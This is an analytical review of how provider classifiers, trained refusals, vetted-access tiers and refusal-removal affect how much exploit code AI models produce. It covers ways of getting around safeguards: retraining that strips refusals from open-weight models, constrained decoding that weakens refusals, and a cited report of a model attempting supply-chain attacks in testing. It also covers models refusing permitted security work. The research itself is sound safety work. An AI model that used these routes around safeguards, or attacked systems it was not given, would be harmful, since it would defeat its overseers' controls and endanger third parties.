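Mythos and Fable have the same parameters, so Mythos is no better at writing exploits. A customer who switches from Fable to Mythos avoids the classifiers that restrict Fable, but the model is still trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic warns approved customers to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even for permitted work. OpenAI, by contrast, changed the parameters of its Cyber models through further training.

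Comparing Fable with Mythos would therefore be close to an ideal paired test, because the classifiers are the only important difference between them. Researchers could give both the same exploit requests, run the resulting code and attribute any difference in results to the classifiers. Anthropic's account of its programme includes no completion rates for the three tiers, so there is no public measurement of how much the relaxed settings change the results.

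Anthropic has also loosened safeguards where users cannot access the model directly. In August 2026 it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. The customer chooses what to scan and receives a list of findings, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. The product has no field for requesting an exploit. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can access and steer a model directly, and that the danger is much lower when they can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch.

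The argument is sound for exploit code, which the product has no reason to return, but weaker for the information needed to write an exploit. A precise description of an unknown flaw helps an attacker, who could then use a less restricted model to write the exploit. The arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own, which is what Anthropic says the product is for.

Firms that use the approved models to serve clients similarly need a separate approval for each service, and Anthropic accepts two kinds of service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review everything the client receives. In a constrained product, the client uses a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible.

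### Adjustable content filters

Some providers also let developers who haven't been vetted as security professionals adjust content filters, but these filters mostly cover risks other than exploit code. In 2025 the main filters on Google's Gemini programming interface covered harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with separate detectors for jailbreaks and for copied text or code. Neither company had a filter specifically for exploit code, although Google's "dangerous content" category was broad enough that it might have caught some requests for it.

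A filter for violent or hateful text is unlikely to flag a working exploit, so loosening it should barely increase the exploit code a model generates. Loosening the filter would also leave the model's trained refusals in place.

Customers who use Claude through a cloud company also need Anthropic's approval for looser cyber safeguards. On Google's and Microsoft's platforms, they link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply there. OpenAI lists Daybreak Blue and Red as versions of GPT-5.6, and Amazon's Bedrock service offers them as separately named models. The name of a filter in a developer's control panel is therefore a poor guide to whether changing it affects exploit generation.

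### One flaw at three levels of access

In May 2026 OpenAI illustrated its levels of access by showing how three configurations handled one published flaw in widely used web software. The configurations were default GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The first request was for a documented proof of concept. Default GPT-5.5 did not provide one, either because the service flagged the chat or because the model declined. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and documentation that included mitigations.

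OpenAI then showed a second request, to run the exploit against a live internet address. This time the Trusted Access version declined and offered to help the user check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it, but the success OpenAI showed was against the vulnerable local copy, not the live address.

In this example, the first relaxation lets the user get an exploit, and the second lets them get the model's help using it on a running system that may belong to someone else. The code needn't change much between the two. A defender can test a patch on a private copy at the middle level, but a penetration tester examining a client's live system needs the most permissive one.

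The examples can't show how often each configuration behaves this way, because OpenAI selected them, printed one response for most cases and gave both requests only to the middle configuration. They also don't fully explain how the middle level works. OpenAI attributed the change at that level to fewer refusals by classifiers, but in the default configuration GPT-5.5 itself sometimes declined the first request, and loosening a classifier should not affect that. The model's answers may vary between attempts, and OpenAI may have shown a successful one, or approved access may also change something else, such as the information the model receives about the user. Repeating the request a hundred times at each level would help to separate these explanations.

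### The August 2026 test

Three months later, OpenAI published rates from its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate test, which measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work such as developing exploit chains, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system. Each model ran at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

| Model and access | Main difference in safeguards or training | Requests completed |
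|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | Standard screening and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | External screening removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Based on an older model; trained mainly to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Built on GPT-5.6 Sol; trained to refuse less and to perform better on some tasks | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI's announcement, Blue access removes the system-level guardrails, so the first two rows compare the same model with and without the external screening.

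Without that screening, Sol still failed to complete 98 per cent of the requests, so most of what stopped it must have been in the model. OpenAI explains that, even without the guardrails, Sol still refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of production systems. Customers with Blue access could therefore use Sol for almost none of this kind of work.

OpenAI nevertheless removed the trained refusals easily. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, and the additional training raised the completion rate from 2.0 to 95.0 per cent. Such training can also remove only some of the refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to be more permissive but still left over 40 per cent of the requests uncompleted, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained of its persistent refusals.

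One of the sample requests OpenAI published with the test was for a tool to bypass a computer's protection of stored browser data. Sol refused it in nearly the same words with the safeguards enabled and under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Even with full safeguards, Sol's refusal reads like the model's own and includes no notice of a classifier block.

### Why the classifiers may still matter

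The test consists largely of requests that the model refuses even without OpenAI's classifiers, so the first two rows aren't evidence that the classifiers do almost nothing.

Suppose OpenAI had sent 1,000 requests to each configuration. Sol would complete 20 without the external screening and 15 with it, so the screening would stop 5. The classifiers may also flag many of the other 980 requests, but that wouldn't change the completion rate, because Sol would fail to complete those requests anyway.

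The same point can be put as a product:

completion rate = share the model is willing to answer × share of those answers that the screening lets through

For Sol, the first factor is 2.0 per cent, so the second must be about 75 per cent for their product to be 1.5 per cent. This means the screen stops about a quarter of the answers it could have stopped, which is a modest effect. The estimate is very rough because it rests on so few answers.

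OpenAI did not report what share of requests GPT-5.6-Cyber completes behind the standard screening. The rate would be about 71 per cent if the screening again let through three quarters of the answers, and under 5 per cent if it let through one in twenty. The published results are compatible with both, so they do not show how far one can rely on classifiers once a model's own refusals have failed.

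Other evidence suggests that classifiers can have a large effect. In the ExploitGym experiment described earlier, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's filters off and none with them on. The model was willing to attempt the tasks, so the filters were the main obstacle. Similarly, a successful jailbreak makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, leaving any separate classifier to catch the output.

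Both results make sense if the model and the classifier both block the most alarming requests but differ on more routine ones. When the model refuses by itself, removing the classifier helps the user very little. But the model may well write a routine proof of concept, so the classifier can determine whether the user gets one. May's example is of this second kind, at least when the service flagged the chat, which is consistent with the middle level of access making such a difference there.

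### How far to trust the numbers

OpenAI ran the test internally and has not published the requests. Outsiders can't check whether the requests resemble what vetted testers ask for, or how the company decided that an answer was complete. A plausible but broken exploit may have counted as a complete answer.

OpenAI created the test to measure how far GPT-5.6-Cyber reduces refusals, and its choice of requests could have strongly affected the results. If it chose requests that earlier models had refused, Sol's rate would almost inevitably be close to zero. If the requests resembled examples from GPT-5.6-Cyber's training, the 95 per cent would overstate the new model's usual rate. OpenAI doesn't describe how it selected the requests, so both remain possible. The company also benefits from both results, since the public model's low rate reassures critics and the restricted model's high rate appeals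 to customers tired of refusals.

The number of requests is also unknown, and it determines whether the smallest difference, between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent, is statistically clear. With 1,000 requests per configuration, the difference would be 15 completions against 20, which could easily be chance. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, each would need roughly 5,000 requests to make the difference clear. A couple of dozen requests would be enough to establish the gap between 2.0 and 95.0 per cent, and no plausible disagreement about grading would eliminate it.

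### Permission and skill

A model can produce more exploits because it refuses less or because it has become better at writing them. OpenAI mainly reduced refusals in GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May 2026, OpenAI said that it did not intend the preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test.

OpenAI aimed at both with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the skills it trained included finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains. OpenAI reported that the model beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, and beat Sol on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. The model did worse than Sol on another internal test, which also rewards good vulnerability reports. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

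Sol, the general model, also led on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write full exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. It scored highest under the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit, which suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored lower partly because it ran out of turns. The Next Web concluded that the specialist model was better at the narrow offensive task but not uniformly better at the work surrounding it. That is fair for reports, but Sol's lead on ExploitBench was on a narrow offensive task.

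Sol ran this test with Daybreak Blue, so the configuration that did best at developing V8 exploits was the same one that completed 2.0 per cent of the advanced requests. Its trained refusals evidently do not cover all exploit development. They depend on what the request asks for and how it describes the work. A benchmark task about a known flaw in an isolated environment is probably less likely to be refused than a request that mentions a production system. The 2.0 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of all exploit work that Sol will do for a Blue customer.

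Relaxing a model's safety settings can only expose skills it already has. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that, in testing, Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Removing Sol's refusals would not by itself have produced those attacks. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6-Cyber in the same risk category as Sol, "High" but below "Critical", so in its judgement the extra training had not given the model the ability to carry them out.

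OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that could be chained to corrupt memory and escape one of the engine's protective sandboxes. Google fixed the vulnerability after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI also reported that the model found more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. It did not say how many of these Sol would have found with the same time and help, so the results demonstrate the restricted model's abilities but not how much its training added to them.

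Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported in September that Astra, another general-purpose model, had overtaken Sol on ExploitBench with a score of 100 per cent. Specialist training seems to add less than a new generation of general models does. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber later scored only about six percentage points more than Astra, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the newer specialist was trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, which is a different goal from refusing less. A permissive model that attacks only the systems it has been given may be more useful to a penetration tester than one that merely complies with requests, but a completion rate doesn't measure that difference.

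## Benchmark studies of chat models under ordinary settings

Most people who ask a chat model for an exploit have no vetted access. To find out what these users get, several research groups have put the same requests to many models. They found refusal rates for exploit requests ranging from about 3 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the requests and the date of the test, so these surveys are a poor basis for ranking the models' safeguards. They better show how willing and able models were to write exploits in a given year.

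### Five teaching labs

Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, described their work as the first systematic study of exploit writing by language models. (A script kiddie is a novice attacker who relies on other people's tools.) The researchers, from UNSW in Sydney and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, took five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection of security lessons for students. Each exercise has a small vulnerable program and teaches one kind of attack:

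- buffer overflow, in which input spills past the memory set aside for it
- return-to-libc, which misuses code that the program has already loaded
- format string, in which the program treats a user's text as printing instructions
- race condition, in which the attacker changes something between a program's check and its next step
- Dirty COW, a well-known race condition in the Linux kernel

Models may have seen the solutions to public exercises in training. The researchers therefore made a second version of each program, with the same flaws but meaningless names for its variables and functions.

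Models often refuse at first, and a person who persistently prompts each one by hand won't treat them all the same way. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to read each answer and write an instruction for improving the exploit, for up to 15 rounds or until GPT-4o judged that nothing more could be improved. The table shows the average percentage of replies in which each model cooperated.

| Lab | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 (8B) | Dolphin-Mistral | Dolphin-Phi |
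|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 100 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 97 |
| Return-to-libc | 100 | 92 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Format string | 100 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Race condition | 92 | 88 | 16 | 91 | 84 |
| Dirty COW | 93 | 100 | 17 | 75 | 92 |
| Average | 97 | 96 | 27 | 93 | 95 |

The two Dolphin models are open-weight models sold as uncensored, yet GPT-4o, with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, cooperated slightly more often than either.

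The models that cooperated produced little working code. The researchers solved every lab themselves and counted the mistakes that would have stopped each model's final code from working. Some models succeeded on the original format string and race condition labs, but none succeeded on any disguised lab. Dolphin-Mistral did best on the originals and made many more mistakes on the disguised versions, which suggests it had been trained on SEED Labs material. GPT-4o typically made only one or two mistakes per attempt.

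Every return-to-libc attempt used an incorrect memory offset, and 60 per cent of the race condition attempts ran the attack only once, although success depends on lucky timing. Jin and colleagues speculated that the models had learned what such attacks look like without learning why they work.

GPT-4o already complied with almost every request, so refusals were not what kept users from getting working exploits. Relaxing its safety settings could therefore have made very little difference.

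The study is small. Five models each attempted two versions of every program once, giving ten attempts per lab, and GPT-4o made only five attempts on disguised labs. Its zero successes in those five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent. Renaming the variables may also have made the task harder in itself, because a variable's name often indicates its purpose, so the gap between the two versions cannot be attributed to memorisation alone.

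A further problem is that GPT-4o was both tester and subject. It may well have phrased its instructions in ways that GPT-4o readily accepts, which would have raised its own cooperation rate relative to Llama 3's. It also judged when an exploit was finished, and a model that misses a mistake when writing code may miss it again when checking. Its work as tester is still some evidence that it lacked strong trained refusals, since a model that had them would have declined to write round after round of instructions for improving attack code.

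The study's finding about ability is now out of date. OpenAI and DeepSeek released their first reasoning models during the research, too late to be included. About a year after the study appeared, Claude Mythos Preview was exploiting the browser flaws in ExploitBench, which are far harder than student exercises.

### Exploits from published vulnerability records

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Cisco, asked 17 models to write proofs of concept for 68 real flaws from the public CVE catalogue. Forty-six were remote code execution flaws, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which give access to files outside the permitted folder. The models received up to six levels of information, from the description of the flaw to security advisories and related material on GitHub.

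GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a published human-written exploit and awarded up to 26 points. The table shows some of the average scores for remote code execution at the second-highest level of information.

| Model | Total (of 26) | Aims at the right flaw (of 5) | Avoids side effects (of 4) | Verifies success (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.96 | 2.99 | 3.56 | 2.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.12 | 2.60 | 3.35 | 2.77 |
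| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.54 | 2.59 | 3.39 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.37 | 2.84 | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o | 7.09 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 | 4.10 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 2.24 |

GPT-5 ranked last of the 17 models, behind some with far less general ability, probably because it refused to write exploits. It had also refused most exploit requests in Chen and colleagues' early tests. They told the judge to give an answer without a real exploit no points on any of the eight criteria except verification, the only one on which GPT-5 scored well. Many of its answers apparently followed the required format but left out the exploit. The published averages exclude rejected answers, but they could still include refusals formatted as answers.

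Nobody ran the code, and nine of the 26 points were for qualities such as avoiding damage to the test machine and documenting the code. A crude exploit that worked could therefore score below a polished one that failed. GPT-5.2 also graded its own answers, which could bias the results, and ranked itself second. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* cites research showing that using judge models from several developers reduces this kind of bias.

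The models improved most when the researchers added structured data from the US National Vulnerability Database to the description and CVE number. Further material helped much less. So a flaw's public record seems to supply most of what a model can use for a first draft, and these records would no longer serve their purpose if defenders kept them private.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined fewer than 10 per cent of requests after small changes to the prompts. Chen and colleagues give this rate in a footnote, as a rough figure that varies between runs. It still implies that in early 2026 an ordinary customer could get a draft exploit for most published flaws from two leading models. The same may not be true of the newest hosted models, because providers have since added stricter classifiers to them.

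### Which requests models refuse

Jin and colleagues found that average cooperation across their five models was lowest on the race condition and Dirty COW labs (74 and 75 per cent) and highest on format strings (93 per cent). They suspected that developers censor race conditions more heavily, but their figures fit this poorly. Both uncensored models also cooperated less on those two labs, and Llama 3, the only model that refused often, cooperated least on return-to-libc. The conversations were short, so some of these differences may be chance.

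*MobileCybench* (2026), a test in which AI agents look for flaws in mobile apps and write exploits for them, recorded refusals by type of attack. Two of its agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and met the same block on Anthropic's side. With Claude Opus 5, the block appeared about equally often whether the attacker had a malicious app on the phone (22 of 52 runs) or was remote (20 of 47). With the other agent, it appeared in 21 of 52 malicious-app runs but only 3 of 44 remote ones.

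Other studies test requests for malicious software more broadly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced MalwareBench in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* and found that 29 models refused an average of 60.93 per cent of its 320 direct requests. Across their tests, the models most resisted requests for denial-of-service tools and code that spreads malware, and least resisted those involving information theft.

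The form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reports that 11 models tested on the benchmark RMCBench refused 40 per cent of malicious requests made in words but only 12 per cent of those that supplied code to work on. Tests on RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents, showed the reverse, with fewer rejections when the risky instruction came in ordinary language. RedCode's agents mostly had to carry out risky operations, and this difference in tasks may explain the conflict.

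The same review cites its authors' unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, but were more willing to write code that would do it. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Safety calls for the opposite pattern, since working code saves an attacker more effort than an explanation does. The gap also makes a benchmark's overall refusal rate depend on what share of its requests ask for explanations. *Code as a Weapon* (Young, 2026) tries to remove this problem by separating 4,748 requests for executable malicious code from 1,923 for harmful security knowledge, so that researchers can report results for each.

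The studies' results differ on which flaws models handle most restrictively. The evidence is stronger that a request's stated purpose affects how models respond. Anthropic tested its models in Claude Code on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or covert monitoring software, and 61 permitted ones, such as scanning a network or testing a website for flaws. It ran each request ten times, with its production classifiers off.

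| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

These models separate the two groups well, but Anthropic chose requests that its policy clearly forbids or clearly allows. None of its published examples is a request for an exploit, and the purpose of such requests is harder to tell.

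### System prompts, sampling and output formats

The system prompt is the setting that ordinary developers use most. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) asked whether it makes a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more likely to refuse. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, including refusing harmful requests, answering directly and asking for clarification, each at three levels of precision. They gave 13 models the same requests under each prompt.

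They separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then:

discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

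System prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. A model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, would refuse about 82 per cent of unsafe requests and 7 per cent of safe ones under the prompts that stressed refusal, compared with about 74 and 4 per cent under those that stressed answering. More precise instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Differences between models were larger than any of these effects.

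The results are least reliable for the newest models. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. They used a small Llama model to sort the answers, and a human checker agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers from these three models.

Some models are much more sensitive to the system prompt than others. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared four alternative system prompts on 36 requests about biological research. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro.

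Neither study used a set of exploit requests, so the size of the effect on exploit code is uncertain. It could be larger, because requests for a proof of concept are often near the threshold at which a model starts to refuse, where a small shift changes many answers. If system prompts mainly move that threshold, a developer who tells a model to be careful with security requests will stop some defenders as well as some attackers.

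*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) cites earlier work showing that changing how a model selects its next words can weaken its refusals. In their own experiments, Zhang, Lu and Li found that forcing a model's output into a fixed format can also weaken them.

They also proposed CodeShield, a defence against the second problem that trains the model to refuse in words when it can and otherwise to write harmless code unrelated to the request. In their tests, models trained this way produced malicious code less often under a forced format than the original models did without one, and lost only a little skill at ordinary programming. The defence is in the model's parameters, so it also protects copies that run without a provider's classifiers, unless someone retrains the model.

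### Differences between models and between dates

Jin and colleagues found a gap of 66 percentage points between Llama 3 and Dolphin-Mistral. This gap does not isolate the effect of removing a model's refusals, because the two models came from different developers and had different training data, and Dolphin-Mistral had probably seen the exercises before. Measuring that effect would require comparing the same model with and without its refusals.

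Differences in skill also make the results harder to interpret. A weak model may comply with every request but produce nothing that works, so its low refusal rate exaggerates the danger. Conversely, GPT-5 is capable but looks unskilled at the bottom of Chen and colleagues' ranking because it withholds the exploit.

Hosted models also change after the test as providers release new versions. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A provider can also retune its classifiers without changing the model. Results can even differ between attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) submitted each request ten times without any jailbreak and found that a service sometimes blocked a request on one try and let it through on another.

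A safety block can end hours of an agent's work and count as a failure of skill. In *MobileCybench*, Anthropic's block interrupted 42 of Claude Opus 5's runs and was the last event in 31 of them. Only 7 of the 42 still triggered the flaw, either because the agent had already saved its exploit or because it carried on after the block. *MobileCybench* does not estimate the score without the block, and notes that the reported score applies to the level of access used in the tests. The same model could score higher for a customer with reduced-refusal access, or lower after Anthropic tightened its classifiers. Open-weight models such as Llama 3 are easier to study in this respect because anyone with the same parameters can repeat the test years later.

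## Open-weight models compared with and without their refusals

Removing an open-weight model's refusals makes it far more likely to answer security requests, but it produces more working code in only some tests. The clearest gains came from a capable model that had refused every request of one kind. When models worked as agents on longer tasks, researchers found few or no refusals to remove, and the altered copies did better than the originals in some tests and worse in others.

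Open-weight models suit this question because researchers can give the same tasks to an original model and to a copy with its refusals removed. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that anyone who has the parameters can cheaply remove most of the refusals. Less is known about what the altered copies can do. Halloran (2026) points out that research on undoing safety training had mostly measured only refusal rates. *Ablating Safety* (2026) holds that a fall in refusals shows only that the refusals are gone, and that an altered model should be called more useful only if its security scores improve without losses elsewhere.

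### Direct questions

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested two model families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 516 questions about carrying out cyberattacks, and an AI judge decided whether the model complied. They measured security knowledge separately, with harmless multiple-choice questions, and had another AI judge rate the quality of the models' answers to 100 trivia questions.

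They made several altered copies of most models. The table shows the copy that complied most often with the cyberattack questions.

| Model | Complied, original | Complied, altered | Security knowledge, original → altered | Answer quality, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 71% | 36% → 36% | 80% → 81% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 98% | 46% → 46% | 93% → 92% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 12% | 100% | 57% → 58% | 97% → 98% |
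| Llama 405B | 5% | 87% | 62% → 62% | 97% → 92% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 73% | 66% | 34% → 35% | 69% → 56% |
| Qwen 7B | 21% | 100% | 53% → 53% | 93% → 93% |
| Qwen 72B | 21% | 99% | 63% → 64% | 97% → 97% |

Compliance rose sharply in every model except the smallest Qwen, which had rarely refused before. The models' knowledge barely changed, so safety training had evidently taught them to withhold information without removing it. But some of the other altered copies lost up to 23 percentage points of answer quality, so removing refusals may make a model noticeably worse at ordinary work.

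A company that adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose may also weaken the model's refusals without noticing. When the researchers trained the 8B Llama further on harmless examples, its compliance with cyberattack questions rose from 1 per cent to between 72 and 84 per cent.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying compliance by knowledge. For the 8B Llama, removing refusals raises the result from 0.005 (0.01 × 0.46) to 0.45 (0.98 × 0.46). They call this difference the safety gap and found that it widens with model size. On the cyber questions, it grows from about 0.24 for the 1B Llama to 0.51 for the 70B, and is about the same for the 405B.

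The "dangerous capability" score is calculated in the same way as working exploits per request, except that the second factor is a multiple-choice score. A model that complied with every request but guessed among the four options would score about 0.25. The altered 1B Llama's 0.26 is hardly distinguishable from that, whereas the altered 70B's 0.58 reflects some knowledge of security. Nobody ran any code, and a model that can pick the right answer from a list may still be unable to write an exploit.

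### From willing to able

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on a task that requires some programming. The researchers gave each model safe Python programs and asked it to make them vulnerable to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a database command. They wanted labelled examples of vulnerable code for training detection tools. The 70 programs included 20 long web applications and 50 short snippets, and each model tried every program three times with its refusals and three times without.

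Three code-analysis tools checked the results, and two of the researchers then examined every program that at least one tool had flagged.

| Model | Programs | Refused, original | Flaw inserted, original | Flaw inserted, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Long | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B | Short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7B | Long | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B | Short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14B | Long | 100% | 0% | 88% |
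| 14B | Short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

The altered copies refused at most 2 per cent of requests in any group. The 14B model went from refusing every request to succeeding at nearly all of them, so it already had the ability before its refusals were removed. The 3B model, which had seldom refused, did not improve. When it failed, it tended to copy the safe program and add a comment, or to change the wrong part of the code.

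The requests involving long programs that the original 7B model refused were apparently no harder than those it answered, at least in this sample of 20 programs. The original model inserted the flaw in about 81 per cent of the cases it did not refuse, and the altered copy inserted it in 90 per cent of all cases.

Inserting a flaw is much easier than exploiting one. The model only has to replace a safe database query with an unsafe one, and the change is specified in the request. An exploit writer has to find a way to reach the flaw from outside and make the program misbehave in a useful way. Carleo and colleagues did not run the programs, and they counted an attempt as a failure if all three tools missed the flaw. They used altered copies of the models only if they passed checks for general quality, so a copy downloaded from the internet could do worse.

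### Agents with little to refuse

OpenAI studied the question in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was deciding whether to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They produced one version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests, and another with additional training in hacking challenges.

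The gpt-oss versions were tested on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find hidden text, and on five simulated networks. Removing the refusals made little difference because the original model had not refused any of these tests. The specialised training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0 per cent unless it received hints. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, OpenAI's strongest hosted model in the comparison.

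Most failures had causes that were not specific to security: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches too early. Repeated attempts would have helped an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that solving 75 per cent of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. That many attempts may be feasible against a private copy of a program but would be conspicuous against a live system.

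The same study got a different result in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and its score rose steeply once it stopped refusing. So the method of removing refusals worked well enough, but in cybersecurity there were no refusals for it to remove.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that its model was safe to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent program or broader training data might have improved the model's performance. Their finding about the model's ability is also more than a year old.

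*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tested more recent models in November 2026. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with refusal-removed copies that other people had published. One of its two tests, CVE-Bench, uses real flaws in web applications and counts only successful attacks, so it comes close to measuring a working-exploit rate. The other used 120 tasks from CyberGym, which counts a crash as a success.

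| Model | Test | Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM | CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM | CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

On the test that requires a working attack, neither altered copy did better than its original. Of the four differences, only GLM's gain on CyberGym is statistically clear. There, the altered copy solved 20 tasks that the original missed, and the original solved 6 that the altered copy missed. The result is fragile, because it would no longer have met the study's standard for significance if both copies had had the same result on one of those 20 tasks.

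The gain also disappeared in results that Zabihi and Pelaseyed obtained for the same 120 tasks from commercial services hosting original and altered versions of GLM. The original solved 69 tasks and the altered version solved 56. Across all 1,507 CyberGym tasks, the scores were 812 and 632. The services may have used different copies of the models, and their agent programs, time limits and grading also differed. The change of set-up more than tripled the original model's score, from 22 to 69, a much larger effect than the one Zabihi and Pelaseyed were trying to measure.

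With DeepSeek at its maximum reasoning effort, the original solved 22 of the CVE-Bench tasks and the altered copy solved 14, although the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. They ran each task only once per condition, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also had an AI model look for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs by the original models. It read the excerpts twice and found none. The models may still have refused, because the excerpts left out most of the text and, in 296 runs, contained none of the model's own prose. Across the study's comparisons, only the altered copy succeeded in 41 cases. The original had run out of steps in 18 of these, and its record showed no proper finish in 22, so ordinary failure is at least as plausible an explanation as refusal.

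### A gain without refusals

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, found the most striking improvement, but also good reasons not to attribute it to removing refusals. They built 30 small security tasks, which included locating a flaw, checking that an attacker could reach it and producing evidence that it could be triggered. Four original models and four copies with their refusals removed attempted each task five times. They also gave every model 20 coding tasks unrelated to security.

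| Model | Security runs solved, original | Security runs solved, altered | Ordinary coding runs solved, original | Ordinary coding runs solved, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

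The altered copies of Google's Gemma models did much better than the originals on security tasks, but the evidence does not support blaming refusals for the originals' lower scores. The original 31B model never refused in its 150 runs. The altered copies also improved even more on ordinary coding, which gives a model no reason to refuse, and David and Gervais had decided to blame security refusals only if there was no such general improvement.

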